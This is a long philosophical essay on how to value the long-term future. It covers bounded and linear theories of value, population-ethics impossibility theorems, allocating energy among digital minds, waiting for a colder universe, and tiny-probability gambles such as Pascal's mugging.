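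The assumption of independence matters more. If all five factors were always equal, the expected value would be 1/6 instead of 1/32, and about 13% of futures would be mostly great. Some correlation is plausible, because a society that thinks carefully about digital minds will probably think carefully about suffering too. The range matters even more. If each factor could vary only between 0.9 and 1, the product could never fall below 0.59, and every future would be mostly great. So the model can't establish that the future is fragile, because it assumes that any single factor can eliminate nearly all the value.

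This assumption is reasonable for some factors. If only conscious experience matters, a galaxy of machines without any is worthless, however well organised they are. It is much less clear that the assumption is reasonable for other factors, such as diversity among happy people.

The number of factors also affects how much anyone could do about the problem. With five factors, raising one from 0.1 to 0.9 makes the future nine times as good and might bring it close to the best. With a hundred, the same change still leaves the future with almost none of the value it could have had, because the other ninety-nine are unlikely to have all gone well.

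### A ceiling on the whole universe

Anyone who finds the linear view's implication for the common-sense utopia absurd can hold that value has an upper limit. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that most such limits don't make a view easygoing.

They think the most natural ceiling applies to the value of the entire universe. Let U be the amount of good that exists elsewhere and x the amount that humanity adds. The value of humanity's contribution is

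f(U + x) − f(U) ≈ f′(U)x

when x is small enough, just as the square-root curve for waterfowl was nearly straight over small losses. Take the bounded function f(x) = x/(x + 1), and suppose that other civilisations have already filled a trillion galaxies. For humanity to fill 20 billion more is then 19.6 billion times as good as filling one. Although the function has a ceiling, someone who accepts it should make choices about these galaxies almost exactly as a linear utilitarian would.

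The argument works only if there is a lot of value elsewhere. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that, on leading theories, the universe is far larger than the part we can observe and may be infinite, and infer that it very likely contains a vast number of alien civilisations. If humans are alone, U is zero and the whole curve applies. Like the running total of square roots, this kind of ceiling therefore depends on a count that may be impossible to obtain.

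The argument also has a mathematical gap, because the approximation depends on how sharply the curve bends near U, and not just on x being small compared with U. For the function in the table, 1 − e^(−x), humanity's contribution is exactly e^(−U) × (1 − e^(−x)). The aliens reduce every human contribution by the same factor, so 20 billion galaxies are still only 1.6 times as good as one, however much exists elsewhere, provided it is finite. A ceiling on the value of the whole universe therefore doesn't always lead back to a linear view.

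However, this function also has a serious drawback if x can be negative. A future whose suffering exceeds its happiness by 20 galaxies' worth scores about −485 million, while the best possible future scores 1. A 1 in 485 million chance of the bad future would therefore cancel out the best one.

### A ceiling on the difference humanity makes

The other option is to cap only the value that humanity adds, whatever exists elsewhere. If the cap is low, one solar system might get most of the way there. Whether this view is easygoing depends on how it combines good and bad things. Let g be the quantity of goods, such as flourishing lives, and b the quantity of bads, such as lives of suffering, in units that cancel one for one at small scales. With the same curve for both, there are two ways to combine them:

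- Separately: V = f(g) − f(b)
- Jointly: V = f(g − b)

One possible future has 10 units of good and 1 of bad, and another has 5 units of good and no bad. Capping good and bad separately with f(x) = x/(x + 1) gives the first future a value of 0.41 and the second 0.83, because the first unit of bad subtracts far more than the last five units of good add. Capping them jointly, by applying f to good minus bad, gives 0.90 and 0.83, which reverses the ranking.

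Under separate capping, the value of the future is extremely sensitive to suffering. Suppose a common-sense utopia around one star reaches half the maximum value that goods can contribute. If the curve is symmetric, one star's worth of misery reaches half the maximum disvalue of bads. Even if a civilisation fills all 10²² stars and uses them almost perfectly, its goods can contribute at most 1, so a single star's worth of bads brings the total down to 0.5 or less. According to MacAskill, the future fails to be mostly great if one part in 10²² of its resources goes to bad ends. The same share of the world's wealth, which he puts at $400 trillion, is about 0.000004 cents.

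The threshold is so extreme because the curve reaches its halfway point at a single star. Suppose the halfway point were instead at 1% of the available resources, or 200 million galaxies. A civilisation could then use just over 1% of the affectable universe, or all of it at 2% of the best efficiency, and still be mostly great. It could also devote nearly 1% to bad ends if it used the rest well.

MacAskill replies in a footnote that as the ceiling rises, a view becomes more like a linear one and no longer fits the intuition that motivated it. He is right about the intuition, since this curve gives the common-sense utopia a value of only about 10⁻²⁰. But views with intermediate ceilings are much less fussy than those at either extreme. Their weakness is that there is no particular reason to choose 200 million galaxies over some other number.

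Any floor on how bad a world can be is hard to defend. If a world is already close to the floor, a small good could justify adding any amount of suffering. Removing the floor avoids this, but then a small chance of a terrible future can outweigh a large chance of a wonderful one, and extinction may look like the safer choice. MacAskill notes that extinction wouldn't be safer if aliens would settle the same galaxies and put them to worse use.

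Joint capping is the only version that Moorhouse and MacAskill accept as easygoing, but they object that it lets tiny changes greatly alter a future's value. A future with a million galaxies of misery, and just enough happy galaxies to balance them, is worth the same as extinction. Adding one common-sense utopia around one star makes the whole future mostly great. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng's variable-value view multiplies average welfare by a function of population size that levels off. This avoids the problem because one more happy solar system hardly changes either number.

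All views that cap only humanity's contribution can also favour a plan that makes the universe worse, a problem MacAskill has analysed with Hilary Greaves and others. Suppose aliens have created either 0 or 10 units of good, with equal probability. Plan A adds 10 units in either case, so the universe ends up with 10 or 20. Plan B adds 21 units if the aliens created none and nothing if they created 10, so it ends up with 21 or 10. Both plans give a 50% chance of 10 units, and otherwise B gives 21 and A gives 20, so B seems clearly better. But if x/(x + 1) applies only to what humanity adds, A scores 0.91 on average and B scores 0.48.

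This is a strong objection. The difference is all that humans can affect, but it doesn't follow that the difference is all that matters.

### Logarithms

Moorhouse and MacAskill say little about logarithmic views. According to a footnote in MacAskill's edition, these views combine the faults of bounded and linear views. They make the value of one region depend on what exists elsewhere, as bounded views do, and they allow a small chance of a vast gain to outweigh a certain, very good outcome, as linear views do. He and Moorhouse also judge them fussier than bounded views.

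That may be true, but a logarithm applied to humanity's contribution still gives much of the available value to futures that fall far short of the best. On the version in the table, 141,000 galaxies, or 0.0007% of the total, give half the available value. A civilisation that used every galaxy at a thousandth of the best efficiency would still achieve about 71%. The worry about small chances is also weaker in practice, because the affectable universe is finite. On this curve, even a 2% chance of controlling all 20 billion galaxies is worse than controlling one for certain. A logarithm does become nearly straight when applied to the whole universe, so a defender would have to count only the difference humanity makes and accept the objections to doing that.

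A reader of Forethought's newsletter asked why anyone would want a hard ceiling on value when a logarithm also gives diminishing returns. The usual answer is that only a ceiling rules out gambles on tiny chances of enormous payoffs, whatever the universe is like. That matters a great deal for a general theory of value, but less for dividing a known number of galaxies.

### Variety as a reason for a ceiling

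So far, ceilings on value have been a way of avoiding unwelcome conclusions, but there are more positive reasons to adopt one. The common-sense utopia seems to most people to contain more than a minute fraction of everything worth having. The expected-utility framework provides another reason, because extending its axioms in the most natural way to gambles with infinitely many outcomes requires value to be bounded. Moorhouse and MacAskill use this framework to measure value, so their method gives some support to the kind of view they criticise.

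MacAskill has since developed a third reason. *The Saturation View* (2026), a Forethought draft that came out of his work with the philosopher Christian Tarsney, begins with two universes of equal size. In one, everyone leads a different, excellent life, and in the other, everyone is a copy of the best-off person from the first. The second has more total welfare, but MacAskill thinks the first is better.

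The saturation view places possible kinds of experience in a space where similar kinds lie close together. Each good experience adds value to its own small region, but it adds less the more that region already contains. In a simplified version with nine kinds, a kind with x units of welfare has value x/(x + 1), so one unit gives 0.5 and three give 0.75. Experiences also contribute to neighbouring kinds, so endless copies of one experience can bring the total close to 6 at most, while a varied population can approach 9. Total value has a ceiling because there are only so many kinds of worthwhile experience.

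This ceiling is better motivated than one set at a number of galaxies, and it answers some of the earlier objections. Alien lives reduce the value of human ones only if they are similar. The view also satisfies the standard axioms, and it gives a reason to stop at some point in a series of increasingly risky gambles for more and more welfare. Value can still be almost linear at familiar scales. With k = 10, the function in Forethought's draft, x/(1 + x^k)^(1/k), stays within about one part in 10,000 of a straight line until it is halfway to the ceiling. A commenter on *The Saturation View* pointed out that many people who aren't utilitarians already share the basic intuition that near-duplicate lives add less and less value.

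MacAskill responds to some of the critics' objections in *The Saturation View: responses to the comments*. Elliott Thornley objected that moving from the uniform universe to the varied one makes some people worse off and nobody better off. MacAskill accepts this, but argues that anyone who values art or nature for its own sake must accept something similar. He adds that most people wouldn't want to spend a very long life repeating their single best moment, even if they never got bored. This second argument depends on treating a whole population like a single life, which many people will resist. Someone who chooses variety for herself gets to enjoy it, but a person whose life is worse for the sake of a varied universe does not.

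Another reader asked what happens if the universe is infinite and varied. Every kind of experience may then already exist infinitely many times, leaving nothing for humanity to add. The draft acknowledges that this may be our situation. It suggests either accepting the result or using a number system with infinitesimals, so that each additional good life still makes an infinitely small difference. Such differences would restore a ranking, but only as a tie-breaker.

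MacAskill thinks the strongest argument against the view comes from very bad worlds. If the badness of suffering levels off, as the value of happiness does, then in a world that already contains enough suffering, adding vastly more along with one slightly happy life could be better than doing nothing. He calls this the "cheap suffering" problem. If the badness of suffering doesn't level off, tiny risks of enormous suffering dominate every decision. He thinks every view that has a ceiling and maximises expected value faces some version of this dilemma.

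The saturation view does not make a good future easy to reach either. MacAskill points out that a civilisation of joyful and very diverse people could still miss most of the possible value if they were all recognisably human, because human lives may include only a small part of all possible worthwhile experiences.

### Being unsure which curve is right

Few people will be certain of any of these views, so Moorhouse and MacAskill also consider how to combine them. They imagine someone who gives equal credence to unbounded utilitarianism, a version with only an upper bound on value, and a version with both upper and lower bounds. On each view, extinction has value 0 and the best feasible future has value 1. The common-sense utopia has value 0.0001 on the unbounded view and 0.8 on the other two, so its average value is about 0.53, which makes it as good as a 53% chance of the best future.

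Setting the best future at 1 on every view is arbitrary, though. It assumes that the difference between extinction and the best future matters equally on all of them, when a linear utilitarian might say that far more is at stake on hers. To show how much this matters, Moorhouse and MacAskill compare two plans:

| Plan | Eutopia | Common-sense utopia | Extinction | Dystopia |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
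| Safety-focused | 5% | 90% | 5% | 0% |
| Upside-focused | 70% | 0% | 20% | 10% |

If the three views are scaled to agree on the gap in value between extinction and the best future, the safety-focused plan is much better, and the upside-focused plan is far worse than extinction. This is because the worst future is assumed to score −10,000 on the view with only an upper bound. If the views are instead scaled to have the same variance across possible futures, the safety-focused plan is only slightly better. A third method uses judgments that pairs of views share, such as how bad a given amount of suffering is, to put all three on one scale. The upside-focused plan is then much better.

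Moorhouse and MacAskill reject the first method because of what it implies about astronomical discoveries. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the affectable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Under this method, someone choosing between options of a fixed size should then have given the unbounded view less than a billionth of its earlier weight. It does seem odd that learning about distant galaxies should so sharply reduce the weight of the view on which they matter most.

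The two methods they find more plausible both give the unbounded view more influence over choices between good futures, but they don't argue strongly for this conclusion, and a footnote in MacAskill's edition argues against it. Before knowing what the universe is like, a believer in unbounded value would want most of her influence to be in universes where far more value can be created than in ours, perhaps infinitely more. That would leave her very little say over the 20 billion galaxies that humanity can reach.

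## Dividing energy and computation among future minds

Suppose digital minds can have welfare, meaning that their lives can go well or badly for them. Whoever controls a star's energy then has to decide how many minds to run on it, of what kind, for how long and when. The curves that relate value to total resources are based on the assumption that every galaxy is used equally well, but how well a galaxy is used depends on these decisions.

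### A trillion minds or a quadrillion

A hypothetical energy budget can run either 10¹² minds with a lifetime welfare of 100 each, or 10¹⁵ minds with a lifetime welfare of 1 each. A welfare of zero means a life that is neither good nor bad for the one who lives it, so all of these lives are worth living, though those in the larger group only barely. If each of the 10¹⁵ minds needs 20 watts, as a human brain does, the budget is 2×10¹⁶ watts, about a tenth of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Each of the 10¹² minds would use 20 kilowatts.

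Population axiology is the ranking of outcomes with different numbers of people. Greaves's *Population axiology* gives the main theories as formulas. Here, n is the number of people who ever live and w is their average lifetime welfare.

- On the total view, a population's value is n × w.
- On the average view, it is w.
- On a critical-level view, it is n × (w − c), where c is a fixed positive level. A life adds value only if its welfare is above c.
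- On a variable-value view like Yew-Kwang Ng's, it is w × g(n), where g rises with n but levels off below a ceiling.

| View | 10¹² minds at 100 | 10¹⁵ minds at 1 | Better plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ | Second |
| Average | 100 | 1 | First |
| Critical-level, c = 2 | 9.8×10¹³ | −10¹⁵ | First |
| Variable-value, g(n) = n/(n + 10¹⁰) | about 99 | about 1 | First |

The last two results depend on numbers that nobody knows how to set. The second plan wins if the critical level is below about 0.9. It also wins on the variable-value view if g reaches half its ceiling at more than 110 trillion minds instead of at 10 billion. Two people who both accept a critical-level view could give the whole budget to different populations only because one sets the level at 0.8 and the other at 1.

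### The trouble with each view

The total view's preference for the quadrillion is a mild case of what Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. His original formulation, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* (2006), is that for any population of at least ten billion people, all with a very high quality of life, some much larger imaginable population would be better, even though its members' lives are barely worth living. Parfit pictured the people in the larger population as having lives of potatoes and Muzak.

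An argument that never mentions totals leads to the same conclusion as the total view, so rejecting that view may not be enough to avoid it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the argument in general terms, and it works with the numbers above. It starts with 10¹² minds at a welfare of 100 and adds another 10¹² at 20, without affecting the first group. The new minds have lives worth living, so it is hard to see how adding them makes things worse. Moving all 2×10¹² minds to 63 then raises average welfare from 60 to 63 and makes everyone equal, which looks like an improvement. If every round adds as many minds as already exist, at a fifth of their welfare, and then equalizes in the same way, the population doubles and welfare falls by 37% each time. After ten rounds, there are about 10¹⁵ minds with a welfare of about 1. Anyone who accepts every step, and thinks "better than" carries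 over from one step to the next, has to prefer this population to the original one.

The average view blocks the first step, but has an implication that is hard to accept. Adding a trillion minds at 90 to a trillion at 100 lowers the average to 95. Adding 25 billion tormented minds at −100 instead lowers it only to 95.1. On the average view, it is therefore better to add the tormented minds than the trillion excellent lives. Gustaf Arrhenius named this kind of result the Sadistic Conclusion.

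Variable-value views have the same problem in large populations, where they behave like the average view, and sometimes in tiny ones. *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies* (Arrhenius, 2000) gives an example using Ng's version, with each extra person adding 90% as much to g as the one before. The population starts with one person at welfare 100. Adding two people at +1 gives a value of about 92, but adding one person at −1 gives about 94.

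On a critical-level view with c = 2, the quadrillion minds at 1 are as bad as 10 trillion minds at −98. Parfit (2016), in *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, thought the name "Sadistic" was unfair because people who hold this view would regret that the suffering minds existed. But he couldn't see how the view could be true. Lowering c makes this result less extreme, but then enormous populations with lives only just above c count as better than smaller, much happier ones, which is nearly the Repugnant Conclusion. Greaves presents this as a dilemma for anyone choosing c.

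### Conditions that can't all hold

Arrhenius proved that these failures aren't due to a lack of ingenuity. His theorem of 2000 covers any ranking of populations that depends only on people's welfare, and it says that no such ranking meets all six of these conditions:

| Condition | What it requires | Who breaks it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dominance | If two populations are the same size and everyone in one is better off than anyone in the other, the first is better | None of the four views |
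| Addition | If it is bad to add people who are worse off than everyone already there, it is at least as bad to add more people who are worse off still | None of the four views |
| Minimal Non-Extreme Priority | For some number n, adding n excellent lives and one slightly bad life is at least as good as adding n + 1 lives barely worth living | Maximin, which ranks populations by their worst-off member |
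| No Repugnant Conclusion | Some population of excellent lives is not worse than any number of lives barely worth living | Total view |
| No Sadistic Conclusion | Adding bad lives is never better than adding good ones | Average, critical-level and variable-value views |
| No Anti-Egalitarian Conclusion | Perfect equality is never worse than inequality among the same number of people with a lower, positive average | Theodore Sider's view, which gives less weight to each successive person, starting with the best off |

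Sider offered his view only to show that such a theory was possible, and rejected it himself because of how it treats inequality.

The proof builds five populations. Take four very low but positive levels of welfare, numbered from 1, the lowest, to 4.

1. Everyone is at level 2.
2. The same number of people, some with excellent lives and the rest at level 1, with a lower average than population 1.
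3. The excellent lives from population 2 and a single slightly bad life.
4. Some of those excellent lives and a group at level 4.
5. The excellent lives from population 4 and a much larger group at level 3, which makes this population as large as population 1.

Population 1 is at least as good as population 2 because everyone in it is equally well off and its average welfare is higher. Population 2 is at least as good as population 3, since otherwise adding a bad life would be better than adding good ones. Non-Extreme Priority implies that population 3 is at least as good as population 4.

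Arrhenius picks the excellent lives in population 4 so that no number of lives at these low levels would be better than them, which is possible if the Repugnant Conclusion is false. Together with the condition about equality, this implies that adding the level-3 group to them is no improvement. If adding the level-4 group isn't bad, population 4 is at least as good as population 5. If it is bad, then by the Addition condition adding the level-3 group is at least as bad, and the same result follows. But everyone in population 5 is better off than anyone in population 1, so by Dominance population 5 is better, which contradicts the chain of comparisons that began with population 1.

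This proof assumes that any two populations can be compared, so someone might escape it by denying that. Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, gave a theorem that requires neither this assumption nor the rejection of the Repugnant Conclusion, which a few philosophers accept. Its five conditions are Egalitarian Dominance, General Non-Extreme Priority, Non-Elitism, Weak Non-Sadism and Weak Quality Addition. The last rules out the *Very* Repugnant Conclusion, in which any number of terrible lives, together with enough lives barely worth living, is better than a population of excellent ones. The total view implies that conclusion too. On that view, a trillion minds at welfare −100 plus 300 trillion at 1 are twice as good as a trillion at 100.

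The later theorem assumes that a finite number of small steps connects any two levels of welfare. Philosophers have since pointed out that someone who denies this can satisfy all the conditions by holding that some goods outrank any amount of lesser ones. That person must then accept that no finite series of slight losses could turn an excellent life into a drab one. The philosopher Teruji Thomas has also corrected an apparent problem with the sixth theorem in Arrhenius's series, the one Arrhenius favours.

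The theorems are about ranking every possible population, but someone with a fixed budget needs to rank only the populations that budget can support. Whether the conflict arises among those populations depends on how much welfare a mind gets from the energy it uses.

### Small minds, large minds and utility monsters

Suppose a mind that uses E watts has welfare proportional to E^b. A budget of B watts can run B/E such minds, so their total welfare is proportional to E^(b−1). In the worked case, a thousand times more power per mind produced a hundred times more welfare, so b is 2/3. Whenever b is below 1, the total view favours the smallest minds that have any welfare at all. When b is above 1, it favours the largest minds anyone can build, as does the average view. The Repugnant Conclusion would then still follow from the total view in theory, but it would not affect how to allocate the power.

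Nobody knows the value of b. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) note that if welfare grows more slowly than the resources a mind uses, insects may already have, in total, far more capacity for welfare than humanity. They think it would be a suspicious coincidence if human-sized minds produced the most welfare per unit of resources, unless some threshold lies near our level.

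Size is one of nine reasons Shulman and Bostrom list why a digital mind might get more welfare from resources than a human can. Others include easy copying, low resource needs and a mental life with less pain. If the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as many years of life. Engineers might also create pleasures more intense than any human has felt. Shulman and Bostrom argue that evolution favored intense pain more strongly than intense pleasure, because an animal can lose all its chances to reproduce within moments in a fire, while no single meal or mating gains it nearly as much. A designer wouldn't have to keep that imbalance.

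Robert Nozick imagined such beings in 1974 to argue against utilitarianism. He called them "utility monsters" because they gain more from any sacrifice than others lose. Shulman and Bostrom prefer the term "super-beneficiaries".

How efficiently a mind turns energy into welfare depends on what welfare is. A mind whose strongest wish is that at least fourteen stars exist takes very little energy to satisfy, so it might be an excellent use of energy if welfare consists of satisfied preferences. If welfare is pleasure and the mind feels none, the energy is wasted. Some theories exclude unreasonable preferences, but Shulman and Bostrom think designers could get around this by making minds that want love, knowledge and achievement and easily find them in virtual reality.

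*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the paper fails to distinguish a single being that gains more from resources than any human could from a very large number of ordinary beings. The objection is fair, because the average and total views value these cases differently. On the average view, adding a trillion minds of average happiness adds no value, while adding one ecstatic mind raises the average slightly. On the total view, either addition matters only by how much happiness it adds to the sum.

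### Length of life, speed and copies

Suppose a mind gains one unit of welfare per year, and a budget allows either one life of a thousand years or a thousand lives of one year. On the total view, the two options are equally good. On the average view, the long life is better, because average welfare per life is 1,000 rather than 1. A critical level of 2 means subtracting 2 from the welfare of each life, so the long life is worth 998 and the short lives together are worth −1,000, even though each year is equally good in both cases. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that if extra years add less and less to a life, the short lives are better on the total view.

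Short lives could become common without anyone deciding that they are best. Shulman and Bostrom expect there to be commercial pressure to delete older minds as soon as newer ones can use the hardware more productively. A deleted mind might be psychologically adult but only a few days old, and capable of living for centuries. If death is bad in itself, and not just because it cuts off future welfare, this turnover would be a great harm that a sum of happy moments leaves out.

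A similar choice arises over how fast minds run. Digital minds might think thousands or even millions of times faster than humans, and Shulman and Bostrom argue that the years that matter are those the mind experiences. They expect doubling a mind's speed to require about twice as much hardware, until speeds near the technological limit. Within that range, the same resources could provide about the same amount of experience in a calendar year to a thousand minds at ordinary speed or to one mind running a thousand times faster. Speed lets someone who already exists experience many more years, which appeals to people who care more about benefiting existing individuals than about creating new ones.

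A civilisation can do more computing with a fixed store of energy if it uses the energy slowly. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, calculated how much computing a civilisation could do in the far future, when its own waste heat would keep it warmer than the surrounding sky. If it uses energy at a rate P, its temperature is proportional to P^(1/4), so the number of bits it can erase with a fixed store is proportional to P^(−1/4). Using the store 10,000 times more slowly allows ten times as many erasures. A mind whose sense of time depends on its rate of computation wouldn't notice the delay.

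Copying a mind takes fewer resources than designing a new one, so the best way to raise total welfare might be to find one excellent mind and run 10¹⁵ copies of it. Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an exact copy is a new person or the same person in a second place. If copies don't count, the welfare of a quadrillion identical minds at 1 adds up to only 1, and even the total view favors the trillion minds in the worked case, provided they are all different.

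A rule that ignores only exact copies is easy to get around, because giving each mind a slightly different memory would make them all count. The rule is more plausible if near-copies count for less, as on MacAskill's saturation view, but then someone has to decide how different two minds must be for both to count fully. People have no practice judging this, since even identical twins live different lives.

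### Replacing humans

Shulman and Bostrom accept that simple utilitarianism has the unwelcome implication that, if super-beneficiaries exist and humans are no longer useful to them, we ought to give them everything and let humanity die out. Milder principles also have problems. An equal basic income for every person, digital or human, could fall below what a human needs to survive as digital minds multiplied. An income that gave everyone equal benefits instead would go mostly to digital minds, since a sum that buys a human one more day might buy a digital mind a year.

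Baum and Owe (2022), in *Earth-Cosmos Binary*, ask whether we should replace humans with something superior in every morally relevant respect if all humans would die. They find the question hard because they are convinced that belonging to a particular species doesn't in itself make anyone matter more. But asking people to bring about their own deaths and those of everyone they love seems unfair. Many moral theories also don't require us to make the world as good as possible, and some people value preserving what already exists.

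Views that Greaves calls "person-affecting" give another reason to refuse. The philosopher Jan Narveson summed up one such view as being in favour of making people happy but neutral about making happy people. If that is right, the good lives super-beneficiaries would have are no reason to create them, and the harm to humans is a reason not to. But Shulman and Bostrom point out that a strict version also gives us no reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations, which most people find unacceptable. And once the new minds exist, they too are people whom our actions affect.

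Both papers propose a compromise. Baum and Owe would preserve Earth and its surroundings for the life already here, and convert the rest of the reachable cosmos into whatever has the most moral value. Shulman and Bostrom compare giving everything to humans, giving everything to super-beneficiaries, and giving humans 0.01% (two million galaxies, for the affectable universe) and super-beneficiaries the rest. They estimate that the split is 99.99% as good as the best option for a total utilitarian, and perhaps more than 90% as good as the best option from an ordinary human point of view.

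The compromise addresses the fear of extinction well, but it would satisfy neither extreme. A strict total utilitarian would still consider two million galaxies poorly used. Someone who values untouched nature everywhere would object to nearly all of it, though Baum and Owe doubt that lifeless planets are worth more as they are than full of life. They call their case strong but not definitive. They also leave open what the rest of the cosmos should be optimised for, so people who agree to protect the Earth would still have to choose between the trillion minds and the quadrillion for nearly everything else.

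### Waiting for a colder universe

By Landauer's principle, energy saved for a colder universe might support far more minds. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that the background radiation will cool for about 1.4 trillion years, until it reaches a floor of about 2.7×10⁻³⁰ degrees above absolute zero. A joule could then erase roughly 10³⁰ times as many bits as it can today. By this estimate, the Earth's mass-energy would eventually power more computing than burning the whole observable universe would now. They proposed that we may not see advanced aliens because they are dormant until then, which they call aestivation, after the sleep of some animals through hot summers.

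The practical gain is probably much smaller. They say a more realistic computer would run at about 10⁻⁸ kelvin, because below that temperature errors from quantum effects limit the hardware and further cooling stops helping. The sky will cool to that temperature in about 270 billion years. The gain over today's 2.7 kelvin would then be a factor of about 270 million, which is 21 or 22 orders of magnitude less than the headline figure.

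Refrigerating a computer is no substitute for waiting until its surroundings are colder. *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales* (2026) explains that the minimum energy per erasure depends on the temperature at which the waste heat finally leaves, however cold the chip is. Deep space is already cold enough for a computer to shed its heat at 10 degrees above absolute zero, which according to *Slysh haloes* (2026) allows about thirty times as many erasures per joule as shedding it at room temperature.

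Erasing a bit means moving its disorder, or entropy, somewhere else. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, argue that Sandberg and colleagues tacitly assumed in their main calculation that this entropy has to go into the background radiation, which takes less energy when the sky is colder. But today's universe is full of matter that is far from maximum disorder and can absorb more. For example, an engine running between a hot object and a cold one can power the erasure and put the entropy into the cold object. One bit of remaining order then erases one bit of error at any temperature, so waiting has no advantage.

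On their analysis, waiting helps only after a civilisation has taken control of all the matter it can reach and used up the differences within it. Even then, it may not help in a more realistic model of an expanding universe. They also argue that irreversibly releasing waste heat into today's relatively warm sky would be wasteful. Their objection to waiting as a general policy is convincing, but it assumes machines that compute almost reversibly and can use nearly any source of order. Sandberg and colleagues' reasoning still has some force for a civilisation that can only burn fuel and radiate heat.

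### A small discount over a billion years

If waiting does produce a larger benefit, whether to wait depends on how much less a later benefit is worth than an earlier one. Economists usually express this as a yearly discount rate. A rate of 0.1% makes little difference over a few decades, but its effect compounds over longer periods.

| Yearly discount | Present value of one unit a billion years from now | Delay after which 20 billion galaxies are worth less than one today |
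| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | about 10^(−4,300,000) | 2,400 years |
| 0.1% | about 10^(−434,000) | 23,700 years |
| One in a million | about 10^(−434) | 24 million years |
| One in a billion | 0.37 | 24 billion years |

Light takes about 2.5 million years to reach Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, so at a discount rate of 0.1% per year, everything outside our immediate neighbourhood is worth practically nothing, including all the minds that could live there. Waiting 1.4 trillion years for a 10³⁰-fold gain is justified only if the discount rate is below about one part in 20 billion per year. For the more realistic gain after 270 billion years, the limit is about one part in 14 billion.

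A yearly chance of losing the stored energy reduces expected value just as a discount rate does, so a store with a one-in-a-billion chance of being lost each year isn't worth keeping for so long. Sandberg and colleagues expect mature civilisations to face very little risk. They also argue that discounting makes sense for the price of goods but perhaps not for well-being itself. Moorhouse and MacAskill list a wrong discount rate among the ways to waste a future, since impatient generations would use up resources that could have supported much more later.

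Even an impatient mind might wait, though. Sandberg and colleagues note that a digital mind could be paused, and that it might then discount by experienced time instead of calendar time. A mind whose concern for the future falls by 1% with every calendar year should use the energy at once, but if its concern falls by 1% with every year it experiences, it can switch itself off for 270 billion years without valuing its later experiences any less. Calendar time and experienced time have never differed much for humans, so we can't tell from experience which of them our impatience follows. We also can't detect a very small discount rate this way, because a rate of one part in 20 billion per year lowers the value of the last year of an 80-year life by only four parts in a billion.

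## Tiny chances of enormous outcomes

A civilisation that stores energy for a billion years may lose it, and a ship bound for a distant galaxy may never arrive. Plans for using the cosmos are therefore gambles, and some offer a very small chance of an enormous benefit. Philosophers disagree about how much such a chance is worth, and every answer they have found has consequences that are hard to accept.

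### Long shots on a linear view

Someone who holds a linear view and ranks options by expected value should think that a 0.001% chance of using all 20 billion galaxies well is worth as much as using 200,000 galaxies well for certain. She should therefore strongly prefer the gamble to a guaranteed good future in one solar system, although the gamble almost always yields nothing. She should accept much longer odds too. If the galaxies contain 10²² stars, a bet that wins them all only if a fair coin lands heads 73 times in a row is still slightly better than one solar system for certain.

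Fanaticism is the claim that for any sure good, however large, and any probability, however tiny, some larger good at that probability is better. A negative version is the claim that for any sure loss and any tiny probability, some larger loss at that probability is worse.

Most people find the positive version very hard to believe. In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney (2023) imagines two options. The first is hundreds of millions of years of prosperity and justice for all sentient life on Earth. The second is a gamble with a one-in-10¹⁰⁰ chance of an even better future, and otherwise everyone dies at once. If fanaticism is true, some future is good enough to make the gamble the better option.

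The affectable universe is too small to contain such a future. On a linear view, using all of it is about 10²² times as good as using one solar system equally well, so nobody should accept odds longer than 1 in 10²² for the sake of galaxies alone. But a person may also give some credence to even more valuable futures, for instance because physics might allow unlimited computing, and setting that credence to exactly zero is hard to justify.

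Pascal's mugging, a story that Eliezer Yudkowsky named and Bostrom retold as a dialogue, involves a tiny credence in an enormous payoff. An unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises you an enormous number of happy days in return. You think he is almost certainly lying, so he raises his offer until the expected value of accepting exceeds the value of the money. You could defend yourself by believing him less the more he promises, but your credence has to fall at least in proportion to the promise. If you give him one chance in a trillion of delivering a galaxy, you must give him no more than one in 2×10²² of delivering 20 billion galaxies.

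### Ten thousand small steps

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show why it is difficult to reject fanaticism simply because of cases like these. In their story, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%. Each later offer multiplies the prize by ten and the probability by 0.999.

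| Trades accepted | Years of happy life promised | Chance of getting them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 90.5% |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | 36.8% |
| 10,000 | 10^10,000 | 0.0045% |

Each trade looks like an improvement, because it makes the prize ten times larger and barely changes the chance of winning. But someone who accepts every trade gives up a guaranteed year of life for a gamble they will almost certainly lose.

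Beckstead and Thomas prove that any way of ranking gambles must have at least one of three features:

- **Fanaticism**, which they call recklessness.
- **Timidity**. For some prize, no increase in its size, however large, makes up for a tiny fall in its probability.
- **Non-transitivity**. One option is better than another, which is better than a third, but the first is not better than the third.

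The proof starts with any prize for certain and supposes that timidity is false. Then a slightly smaller probability of some larger prize is better. That gamble can be improved in the same way, and a finite number of small reductions takes the probability from 1 down to any positive value. If "better than" is transitive, the last gamble is better than the original certainty, so fanaticism follows. Shrinking the reductions so that the probability approaches some level without reaching it doesn't block the proof, because once the probability is close to that level, one more small reduction takes it past.

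The argument resembles the one that led from a trillion excellent lives to a quadrillion drab ones. But it is harder to block by claiming that one step is bigger than it looks, because, as Beckstead and Thomas point out, there is no natural boundary between high and low probabilities.

Larry Temkin is among the few philosophers who deny that "better than" is transitive. Someone who agrees with him can prefer each ticket to the one before and still prefer the first to the last. But she may then pay a small fee for every trade, including the one that gets her original ticket back, and be willing to repeat the cycle.

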